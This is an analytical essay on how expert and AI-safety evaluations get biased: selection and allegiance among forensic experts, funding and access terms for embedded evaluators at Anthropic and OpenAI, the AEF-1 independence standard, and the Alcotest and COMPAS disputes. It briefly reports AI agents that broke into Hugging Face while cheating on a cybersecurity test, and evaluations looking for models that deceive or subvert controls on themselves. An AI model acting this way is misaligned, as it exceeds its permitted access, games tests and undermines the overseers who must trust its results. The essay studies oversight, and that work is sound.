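In the models of shading, an expert argues for whatever figure suits the client. Real experts have views of their own, but a developer can still get a low figure from an honest one in two ways. One is selection, where the developer looks for an expert who already believes that medical chatbots are fairly safe. The other is allegiance, where the developer hires anyone competent and benefits as the expert's own judgement drifts towards the side that hired them. A regulator that assigned experts to the parties at random would prevent selection but not allegiance.

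### Choosing an expert who already agrees

Suppose honest experts' estimates of the chatbot's rate vary as much as the results of different test designs did. If each side consults ten experts and hires the one whose estimate suits it best, the two hired experts will report about 6.9% and 13.1% on average. These are the same averages as when each side reports the best of ten tests, but here each expert runs one test, reports it in full and believes the result.

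Kim (2016), in *Adversarial Bias, Litigation, and the Daubert Test*, quotes an example from the legal scholar Haw. If 99 out of 100 experts agree and one side calls the one who disagrees, the court hears one expert on each side.

Experts also choose whom they will work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whether they would evaluate a defendant in a death penalty case for the defence, the prosecution or the court. 68% would work for all three and 20% for none. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and this group supported the death penalty least, averaging 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 3.3 for those who would work for all three. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. The 9% is only 18 people, but it shows how a pool of experts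 can become lopsided before any lawyer picks from it. The same could happen in chatbot evaluation if researchers who distrust AI companies turn down their contracts.

### Drifting after the hire

Some American states can keep sex offenders in custody after their sentences if a court finds them dangerous enough. Psychologists on both sides often score the offender on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a 40-point rating of psychopathic traits. In 23 such trials in Texas, experts for the prosecution gave higher scores than experts for the defence. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives the effect size as 1.03, so the averages were about one standard deviation apart. But lawyers had chosen these experts, so the gap could have come from lawyers selecting experts who already leaned their way, from experts favouring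 the side that hired them, or from both.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated the effect of selection from the effect of being hired by one side by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The experts received free training in the PCL-R and in the Static-99R, a more standardised tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, and returned some weeks later for what they thought was a real consultancy job at $400 for the day. Each met for about 15 minutes with a lawyer who posed as a prosecutor to half of them and a defence lawyer to the rest, and who hinted at more work to come. They then all scored the same offenders' files. Because the experts were assigned to sides at random, selection could not explain a difference in the scores.

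On the PCL-R, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution scored the three main files about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence, with effect sizes from 0.55 to 0.85. If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender above a randomly chosen defence expert 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. On the Static-99R, the effects were smaller, from 0.14 to 0.42, and statistically significant for only one of the four files, according to the commentary *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013).

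Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that in 29% of all possible pairings on the PCL-R, the prosecution expert scored the offender more than six points above the defence expert. Normal measurement error should produce this result less than 3% of the time. Allegiance accounts for only part of the excess, because the experts also disagreed a great deal for reasons unrelated to who had hired them. A three-point gap with an effect size of 0.7 implies that scores from experts on the same side had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. With that much variation, the prosecution expert would score more than six points higher in 16% of pairings even if there were no allegiance effect.

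It isn't clear why they drifted. *Adversarial allegiance* (2015), which summarises a review by Murrie and Boccaccini, lists as possible causes loyalty to the team, a tendency to look for evidence that confirms one's expectations, and the wish to earn more money. The lawyer's short briefing could have triggered any of these. The experts' experience and attitudes did not predict who would drift. When the researchers asked afterwards who was most at risk, the experts tended to name people unlike themselves. Older experts blamed younger ones, and public employees blamed private practitioners.

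Later experiments have had mixed results. Short had 82 people read a police interrogation along with one legal team's emails and expert report, and they tended to side with that team. They may have been responding to one-sided information, since they saw nothing from the other team. Reminding people of an expert's duties did not reduce this tendency in a follow-up, but the follow-up had only 38 participants. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes two earlier projects that used the same letters from opposing lawyers, and only one of the projects produced allegiance.

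In Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students assessed an ambiguous accusation of child abuse. Those with a letter from the defence rated the accusation's credibility at about 20 out of 100 on average, compared with 27 for those with a letter from the alleged victim's lawyer. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When choosing the most compelling evidence, the defence group also picked more evidence against the accusation, and that difference was just significant. A structured method for comparing hypotheses made no significant difference to either result. The participants earned €5 or €7 for about half an hour online, with no prospect of further work, so it would be surprising if they had favoured the side that hired them as much as the professionals did.

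Allegiance is probably strongest where an expert has to use judgement. It was larger on the PCL-R, where evaluators must decide, for example, whether someone is "glib", and Otzipka and Volbert cite an experiment in which it appeared mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. With the chatbot, it would affect the grading of borderline answers more than the count of plainly dangerous ones. But experts who agree on a count can still interpret it differently. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed 109 evaluators for *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* and found that those who usually worked for the defence preferred to report scores in the ways that conveyed the lowest risk.

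Selection may still matter more than allegiance. If chatbot experts' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, an allegiance effect size of 0.85 would put two randomly assigned experts 1.7 points apart on average. Without any allegiance effect, the average gap would be 2.3 points if each side hired the more favourable of two experts, and 6.2 points if each hired the most favourable of ten. These last two figures assume that each side knows in advance what every expert will conclude, which overstates what it could know. But some evaluators in the 2013 experiment gave higher PCL-R scores than others on every file, and a lawyer who often hires experts could learn who they are.

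A regulator can't assume that the truth lies halfway between two such experts. In *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) had two independent raters rescore 44 of the Texas offenders whom experts on both sides had scored. The raters' agreement with each other was 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.29 with the state's experts and 0.14 with the defence's. The raters also gave significantly higher scores than the experts had. But they worked only from files, so their scores are not a perfect standard either.

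### When a neutral expert will do

Kim shows that whether a party gains from hiring a partisan expert depends on who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if nobody presents evidence. The model has one hidden piece of evidence, which each side's expert may or may not find. A neutral expert reports it whichever side it helps, while a partisan reports it only if it helps the client. Neither can forge evidence, and the decision-maker can't tell which kind of expert is speaking.

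Suppose the critic bears the burden of proof, so the chatbot stays on sale unless someone presents evidence of danger. The regulator is initially 60% confident that the chatbot is safe enough, the evidence points the right way 80% of the time, and each expert has a 60% chance of finding it. The evidence therefore points to danger 44% of the time. If the developer employs a hired gun, it loses only when the critic's expert finds that evidence, which happens 26% of the time. If it employs a neutral expert, it loses when either expert finds the evidence, which happens 37% of the time. The developer therefore prefers the hired gun.

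The critic gains nothing by hiding evidence. If its expert finds that the chatbot is safe, the critic loses whether it reports this or stays silent. It wins 26% of the time with either a partisan or a neutral expert, so it might as well hire a neutral one.

This works most simply when a fixed rule decides who bears the burden. If the regulator can decide what silence means, it will take the hiring into account. If the developer always hired partisan experts and the critic never did, silence from both would suggest that the developer was hiding something. The regulator's confidence would fall to 47%, and the regulator would withdraw the chatbot. With these figures, the burden can stay on the critic only if the critic hires a partisan at least one time in six.

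A party that is indifferent between neutral and partisan experts has only a weak reason to hire a neutral one, and Kim notes that this indifference disappears if experts can fabricate evidence. It also depends on there being only one piece of evidence to find. A developer that had to prove its chatbot safe could still gain from hiring an expert willing to run ten tests and report only the best result, so shifting the burden of proof to developers would not guarantee neutral testing.

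Court records do not settle whether litigants behave as the model predicts. In a set of American criminal appeals that Kim cites, trial judges had admitted 96% of the prosecution's experts and 8% of the defendants'. The gap could mean that defendants, who usually have no burden of proof, hired more partisan experts. It may also arise because defendants bring most of these appeals, and a judge's refusal to hear their expert is a likely reason for appealing. A study of civil cases found no significant difference between the two sides.

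### Expert fees in shareholder lawsuits

When shareholders sue a company for misleading them, each side usually needs an economist to argue about how much the share price fell as a result. In *Expert Asymmetry*, Callister, Granato and Pang (2026) searched the records of about a decade of US securities class actions, covering every case that survived the company's first attempt to have it dismissed. They found 1,289 appearances by experts.

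Of the 140 experts who appeared more than once, 89% appeared for one side only. If a coin toss had decided each appearance, at most about half would have stayed on one side. One expert worked for plaintiffs 75 times, and the consulting firm Cornerstone appeared for defendants 181 times and never for plaintiffs. These counts don't show whether each side hired experts who already leaned its way (selection) or experts came to favor the side that hired them (allegiance). Experts could also have stayed on one side to avoid having to explain away earlier testimony.

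Economists for the defence charged an average of $1,149 an hour, compared with $839 for those hired by plaintiffs. The true gap may be larger, because some defence experts also receive a share of what their firm bills. Defence experts were also more likely to have doctorates and posts from highly ranked universities. The companies evidently thought these experts were worth the extra money, though neither the higher fees nor the credentials prove that their evidence was better.

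Callister and colleagues trace the gap to how the lawyers earn their fees. The plaintiffs' law firm pays for experts upfront and receives roughly 25% of any settlement, or nothing if the case fails. The company bears the full cost of losing, directly or through higher insurance premiums.

Suppose a $100,000 expert would raise the plaintiffs' chance of winning $10 million from 20% to 23%. The increase is worth $300,000 to the plaintiffs and their lawyers together, but only $75,000 to the lawyers, so the lawyers do not hire the expert. The company would pay $100,000 to lower the plaintiffs' chance by three percentage points, because that would save it $300,000 on average.

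In practice, plaintiffs' lawyers can recover their expenses from a settlement, so an expert costs them money only if they lose. This makes them less reluctant to hire one. With a 77% chance of losing, the expected cost is $77,000, still slightly more than the expert is worth to them. If the expert raised the chance of winning from 50% to 53%, the expected cost would be $47,000 and they would hire the expert. The lawyers are therefore most reluctant to hire when a case is risky. *The Business of Securities Class Action Lawyering* (2023), a study of nearly 2,500 cases, found that judges do not systematically allow for a case's difficulty or the risk of recovering nothing when they set fees, so lawyers can't count on a larger share in such cases.

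*You Get What You Pay For* (Campos, 2025) compares these lawyers with estate agents, who put more into marketing their own homes than their clients'. The fee gap may have other causes, such as large companies being used to expensive advisers. But Callister and colleagues also found that the gap in spending on experts grows with the damages at stake, as their model predicts.

A better contract could remove the problem in some individual lawsuits. If the client paid 75% of the expert's bill, the lawyer would bear 25% of the cost and receive 25% of the gain, and so would hire the expert whenever their combined gain exceeded the bill. Granato and colleagues think the problem is probably unavoidable in class actions, where thousands of people with small claims would have to share the bill.

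### When one side has more at stake

The same reasoning extends the contest between the developer and the critic, which so far gave each side the same stakes. Let the ruling be worth Vc to the critic and Vd to the developer. Each still spends until the last dollar just pays for itself:

x = r·Vc·p(1 − p) for the critic

y = r·Vd·p(1 − p) for the developer

Dividing one by the other gives x/y = Vc/Vd, so each side spends in proportion to its stakes. Putting this into the contest function gives the critic's chance of winning:

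p = F·Vc^r / (F·Vc^r + (1 − F)·Vd^r)

Suppose the critic is right, with a merit of 0.8, r is 1 and the ruling is worth $1 million to the critic.

| Developer's stakes | Critic spends | Developer spends | Critic wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $160,000 | $160,000 | 80% |
| $2 million | $222,000 | $444,000 | 67% |
| $4 million | $250,000 | $1 million | 50% |
| $10 million | $204,000 | $2.04 million | 29% |
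| $20 million | $139,000 | $2.78 million | 17% |

If the critic is right but its opponent has four times as much at stake, the larger stakes cancel out the advantage of being right. As the opponent's stakes grow, the critic first spends more because the contest is getting closer, then less as its chances of winning fall. When the opponent has $10 million at stake and the critic has $1 million, the critic still spends more than it did when the stakes were equal, but it wins 29% of the time instead of 80%.

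These figures also assume the critic can raise the money. If it could raise only $50,000 against a developer with $10 million at stake, the developer would need to spend only about $1.2 million, and the critic would win 14% of the time.

If r is only 0.5, the critic wins 56% of the time against a developer with ten times as much at stake. The formula also assumes that the regulator doesn't adjust for the difference in budgets. A regulator that knew of a tenfold difference could give the critic's evidence more weight, if it could tell how much of the developer's case came from the extra money.

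### A hundred tests against ten

The harm from unequal spending depends on what the money buys. When each side reported its best result out of ten test designs, the midpoint of the two results was 10%, the true rate. If the developer tries 100 designs and the critic still tries ten, the developer reports 5.0% on average and the critic 13.1%, so the midpoint falls to about 9%.

That is a small effect for ten times as many tests, because each additional test is less likely to beat the best result so far. Under the rule that withdraws any chatbot with a rate above 8%, a regulator using the midpoint would wrongly keep this one on sale about 8% of the time, up from about 1% when both sides ran ten tests. The critic's first few tests matter most. If the critic could afford only one, the midpoint would average 7.5%, and the regulator would get the case wrong about two-thirds of the time.

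A tenfold difference in stakes distorts the regulator's estimate far more when the parties report individual answers and the regulator just counts them. In the earlier example, the critic reported only dangerous answers and the developer only safe ones, and the two selections cancelled out. Suppose each percentage point of the regulator's estimate is still worth $10,000 to the critic but is now worth $100,000 to the developer. The critic asks about 109 questions and reports 11 dangerous answers, while the developer asks about 1,087 and reports 978 safe ones. The regulator then estimates that 1.1% of answers are dangerous.

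As with the best of ten tests, the regulator could correct the error if it knew how much testing went into a report. Here it could divide the 11 dangerous answers by the 109 questions the critic asked, and get 10%.

### Why critics underspend

The developer receives nearly all the profit from keeping its chatbot on sale, while a critic usually receives only a small part of the benefit from having it withdrawn. Suppose withdrawal would spare patients $10 million worth of harm, but the patients' organisation represents only a tenth of them. If the organisation cares only about its own members, it pays the whole cost of its expert for a tenth of the benefit. Its stakes are then $1 million, and it wins 29% of the time against a developer with $10 million at stake.

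Patients outside the organisation could contribute, but each would prefer to let the others pay. A dedicated funder that cares about all the patients can fix this by sharing the cost. If it pays 90 cents of every dollar the organisation spends on the case, the organisation bears a tenth of the cost and gets a tenth of the benefit, so it spends as if the full $10 million were at stake. Each side then spends $1.6 million, and the critic wins 80% of the time. The organisation contributes $160,000 of its own money, less than the $204,000 it would have spent alone.

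A fixed grant may do much less. An organisation that already planned to spend $204,000 could accept $100,000 for the case, cut its own contribution by the same amount and run the same tests. The grant adds to spending only if it is larger than the organisation's planned budget, or if the organisation could not have raised the money otherwise.

Funding can also favor the critic too much. A funder that wants AI out of medicine might value a chatbot's withdrawal at $50 million, regardless of how often it gives dangerous answers. If the funder backed a critic that was wrong, with a merit of only 0.2, against a developer with $10 million at stake, the critic would win 56% of the time.

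## Who pays for AI evaluations and who controls access to the systems

A critic with enough money can put thousands of questions to a chatbot that is already on sale. But testing an unreleased model, reading the training records or seeing how the safeguards work requires access, meaning permission and the technical means to test a system beyond what the public can do. Only the developer can grant that access, so an evaluator that takes no money from the developer may still need its goodwill.

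Funding and access for AI evaluations became a practical problem in 2026. In July, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. The terms that followed vary widely between evaluators.

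### Inside Anthropic

In October Anthropic gave employee-level access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows unpublished material to outsiders and lets them publish their conclusions. The six have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

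Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can make METR remove information in narrow categories set in advance, but Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may tell readers whether it thinks a cut was justified. The six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves very few people able to check the team's conclusions against the evidence.

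METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that METR would use its own funding for this work. Some critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, still doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a weaker position. It is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterward, which makes the review something like a probation period, even if no one intended that.

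In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says it will fund the consulting firm Accenture's evaluations directly for now, though it would prefer pooled or government money in the long run. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

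Accenture could lose sales as well as its fee if its report frightened Anthropic's customers, because the two firms already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition.

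### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI chose four organisations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they can publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI planned for this delay from early on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company wanted time to fix any faults before the public learned of them. This is a sensible precaution when the fault is a security hole, but a delay also suits OpenAI when a result is merely embarrassing.

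Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of payment and access terms. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff members and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but OpenAI's board-level safety committee will get the full report.

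Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo researchers to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI picks the employees the researchers may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to hide data just because it is unfavourable.

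Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee outside the approved group contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Few employees with something awkward to report would want OpenAI involved from the start. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, think the limits could leave Apollo without a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

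METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than it had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work and notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. A company that agrees the scope in advance can keep a question out of the report without redacting anything.

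None of this gives assessors the same access as an employee, as Transluce says. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It has also said assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list.

### Fees and admission

Suppose a laboratory has tested the medical chatbot and could justify reporting either 10% or 8%, depending on how it grades borderline answers. Reporting 10% instead of 8% makes the developer 30 percentage points less likely to hire the laboratory again. If another contract would bring $500,000 in profit, reporting the lower figure raises the laboratory's expected profit by $150,000.

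Suppose a foundation funds the laboratory and the developer pays nothing. If losing access to the company would reduce the foundation's funding for the laboratory by $500,000, the lower figure is still worth $150,000.

A laboratory can replace lost fees more easily than lost access. If work for other developers made up half its lost profit, it would have only $75,000 at stake, but no other client could let it test this developer's unreleased models again.

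METR takes no money from AI companies, so OpenAI had no fee to withhold over METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI did control access. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit got two days on site, and later invitations brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A larger grant might have paid for more researchers, but it could not have bought more time on site.

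Under most of the new arrangements, the evaluator can also hope for something larger from the developer, and the developer will often be deciding whether to offer it while the evaluator is writing its report.

| Evaluator | What the developer can keep out of the report | What a further invitation would bring |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Continued access close to an employee's |
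| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anything, since it must approve publication | Possibly more access and freer publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential evidence and unconfirmed staff accounts | The broader access that Apollo hopes for |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information and results on internal-only models | About eight weeks in 2027, with deeper access |
| METR at OpenAI | Confidential information | A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, still under discussion |

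Evaluators face pressure to soften their reports even when the developer pays them nothing, but they won't necessarily give in to it. OpenAI invited METR back after the report on the break-in, so one awkward subject was not enough to end the relationship. A developer that dropped METR after harsh findings would also have to explain its decision while METR staff were still working at a rival. Donors may also discourage leniency, since a foundation that wants stricter oversight is unlikely to want to fund a laboratory that is lenient with companies.

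The pressure also affects the people evaluators talk to. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report, citing a breach of trust over sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, the three dispute this, and OpenAI denies that safety concerns were the reason. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

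### What critics can test

Critics such as campaign groups, newsrooms and people suing a developer mostly use products that anyone can buy, so the developer has no invitation to withdraw. Their money comes from donors, readers, advertisers or, in a lawsuit, the plaintiff or the plaintiff's lawyers.

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group funded by charitable trusts and public donations, published a test of ChatGPT called *Fake Friend*. The group graded 1,200 answers to 60 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and judged 53% of the answers harmful. It had chosen the prompts because they were risky, so the result shows what a determined teenager could get from ChatGPT but doesn't measure how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer.

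The New York Times is both a news organization and a plaintiff. When it sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, it attached 100 examples of a model reproducing its articles. OpenAI responded that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get them. The examples alone may be enough for a copyright claim, but estimating how often the model reproduces articles would also require the number of attempts. The nonprofit parent of Mother Jones has also sued OpenAI, and the magazine disclosed the lawsuit below its criticism of the November agreements.

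Governments can also be critics, and they have public money. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face event as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

Public access is enough to investigate much of a dispute about a product's answers. The patients' organisation could ask the medical chatbot 10,000 questions without anyone's permission, unless the developer closed its account. But it couldn't get the developer's record of what patients ask, and without that record neither the regulator nor the critic can tell whether the test questions resemble ordinary use. This is the hardest part of the dispute, and it would remain hard under the most generous access terms now on offer, since even METR's employee-like access to Anthropic excludes customer data, presumably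 for good privacy reasons.

Critics who are independent of developers aren't necessarily neutral. A campaign group that tested a chatbot and found almost nothing wrong would have done useful work, but it might struggle to raise money with the result. It could also decide not to publish, and the developer wouldn't know that it had run the test.

### When the company under review pays

Embedded evaluators are more like credit rating agencies than partisan experts, because they don't argue for a side and the public expects them to find faults. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid, which gives the agency a reason to rate generously.

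Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. The gap made it possible to measure the effect of the change. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came in bonds with higher expected fees or weaker borrowers, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

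In a trial, the other side's expert would challenge a generous figure. A credit rating has no opposing report, and competition among agencies can make the problem worse because an issuer can switch to a more lenient one. Likewise, a chatbot developer could get figures from several honest laboratories and publish only the lowest. A regulator might discount that figure if it came from the developer's own expert, but would be less likely to if it were labeled "independent".

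Accenture fits the comparison with rating agencies best, since Anthropic both chose it and pays it. The unpaid evaluators fit less well. They also need an invitation to evaluate an unreleased model, whereas a rating agency can sometimes rate a company uninvited by using its published accounts.

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as "hire" suggests, an auditor that displeases its client could lose the work. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the auditors may start before it is settled what they should check. The agreement is voluntary, and OpenAI already says its four assessors will help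 it meet its commitments.

It is unclear how much a lenient evaluator would harm AI testing as a whole. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with evaluator capture, in which the evaluator comes under the influence of the companies it scores. In one version, fixed rules determined what companies, funders and the regulator did, and in the other, language models made those decisions. Capture had opposite effects in the two versions.

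The disagreement shows only that the harm from capture depends on how the simulated organisations behave, not that capture is harmless. Nobody has shown that either kind of agent behaves like a real company. The language-model version also had fewer runs, so its results are less certain. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses to test elsewhere, and this result should also be treated as a hypothesis.

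### The dispute over AEF-1

Evaluators have tried to set rules for their own independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It covers access to the model, pay that depends on the findings, and when evaluators should step aside. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including shareholdings, and complete a checklist that asks whether anyone on the team currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. Transluce will use AEF-1 to report the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

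Researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, the standard's most detailed critic, traced the money and careers behind the Forum's members in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). Wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies had funded the groups that inspect oil companies, and argues that independence depends partly on whether a reasonable outsider would believe in it.

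These ties are a fair reason for doubt, but they don't show which way the evaluators lean. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a favorable report on the company, while a donor who gives because AI seems dangerous might prefer an alarming one, and some donors could have both motives. Comparing these evaluators' findings with those of groups without such ties would provide better evidence than listing the ties.

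People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to the AEF-1 standard, the only reply Bak-Coleman reports. In a second post prompted by this reply, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked for gaps in the standard and found several, with examples.

The checklist covers only current employment, so it misses people who have just left a company or are about to join one. Scientific journals usually look back further; PNAS asks about the previous 48 months. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer on simultaneous employment was "No". METR disclosed the discussions in the disclosure section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but the checklist question had not required it to. In another METR report, on OpenAI, the checklist omitted a contributor's recent job at that company.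 Extending the question to cover the past few years would fix this with very little burden, since people would only have to disclose a past job and would not be barred from the work.

A competitor's stake in an evaluator is harder to deal with. AEF-1 does not expressly stop one AI company from controlling another's evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Here, too, the direction of any bias is hard to guess, because Goodfire has ties to both companies.

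Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with future access, because an evaluator may go easy on a company to be invited back. This seems to be the most serious of the objections, and better disclosure would do little about it. Nearly every evaluator could state in its reports that it hopes to return, and a regulator would still not know whose findings that hope had changed.

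## Whether AI developers and their critics are in the position of litigants

Economists developed most of the models of spending, selective reporting and shading with lawsuits in mind. The models apply to an AI developer and a critic who each commission an evaluation only if five premises hold:

1. The two sides dispute the same question.
2. Both sides can gather evidence on it.
3. Someone must decide between them.
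4. What each side gains depends on that decision.
5. The decision-maker can check the evidence.

The medical chatbot example mostly assumes these five conditions. Real disputes over software can meet all of them, though the clearest case involves an ordinary program rather than AI.

### A breath tester in court

Twenty people charged with drunk driving in New Jersey asked the courts to reject the state's evidence from the Alcotest, a machine that estimates the alcohol in a driver's blood from a breath sample. Acting for the state's Supreme Court, a retired judge heard four months of testimony and found the machine reliable. But Draeger, the manufacturer, had refused to let the defendants see the Alcotest's source code, so experts could only check whether the machine gave the right answer for samples with a known alcohol content.

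Draeger then joined the case, and an order in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun* (2007) let the defendants have the code examined at their own expense. They had seven days to name an independent software firm. Draeger could object and propose another, and the retired judge would choose if the two sides couldn't agree. The firm had 90 days to report to everyone involved.

The defendants' expert reported thousands of programming errors. The state and Draeger replied that most were matters of style. In its final ruling, *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court found that only one of the four main problems in dispute could produce a wrong result. The machine took two readings from each breath by different methods. If the readings from the first two breaths differed too much, the driver gave a third breath, which made six readings. The program had room for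 only four, so it could lose the lowest reading and report a higher one instead.

Draeger's expert had found this error. Draeger's programmer admitted making it and supplied a formula for correcting past results. The programmer also revealed an adjustment for ageing sensors that both independent reviewers of the code had missed. So the side with a reason to hide faults supplied two of the most useful facts in the case. Draeger may have expected others to discover them anyway, and it also benefited from being candid, since the retired judge called the programmer's testimony "completely reliable".

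The court admitted the machine's results on the condition that the state recalculate every result that came from three breaths, recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year, and turn an error detector back on. In 2013 the court rejected a claim that the state had not complied (Insurance Journal, *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest*, 2013). In a later case, the New Jersey Supreme Court considered a fault in how the police calibrated the machines, which no review of the code could have caught. In 2018 the justices excluded results from machines that had missed a required temperature check, which affected more than 20,000 people.

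### Whether the two sides mean the same thing

In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that a program called COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Courts use COMPAS to help estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white ones.

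Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied with an analysis of much the same data. Among defendants with medium or high scores, about 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants went on to reoffend, so such a score indicated roughly the same risk for both groups.

Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 people reoffend in one group and 300 of every 1,000 in another. In each group, a program gives high scores to 70% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of its high scores prove correct, so it passes Northpointe's test. It gives 583 high scores in the first group, of which 233 are wrong, and 350 in the second, of which 140 are wrong. It fails ProPublica's test because those wrong scores go to 47% of the people who don't reoffend in the first group but only 20% in the second.

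Researchers soon proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can give equally reliable scores to both and also make each kind of error equally often in both. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS with written warnings, but the case was one defendant's appeal and did not require the court to choose between the two measures.

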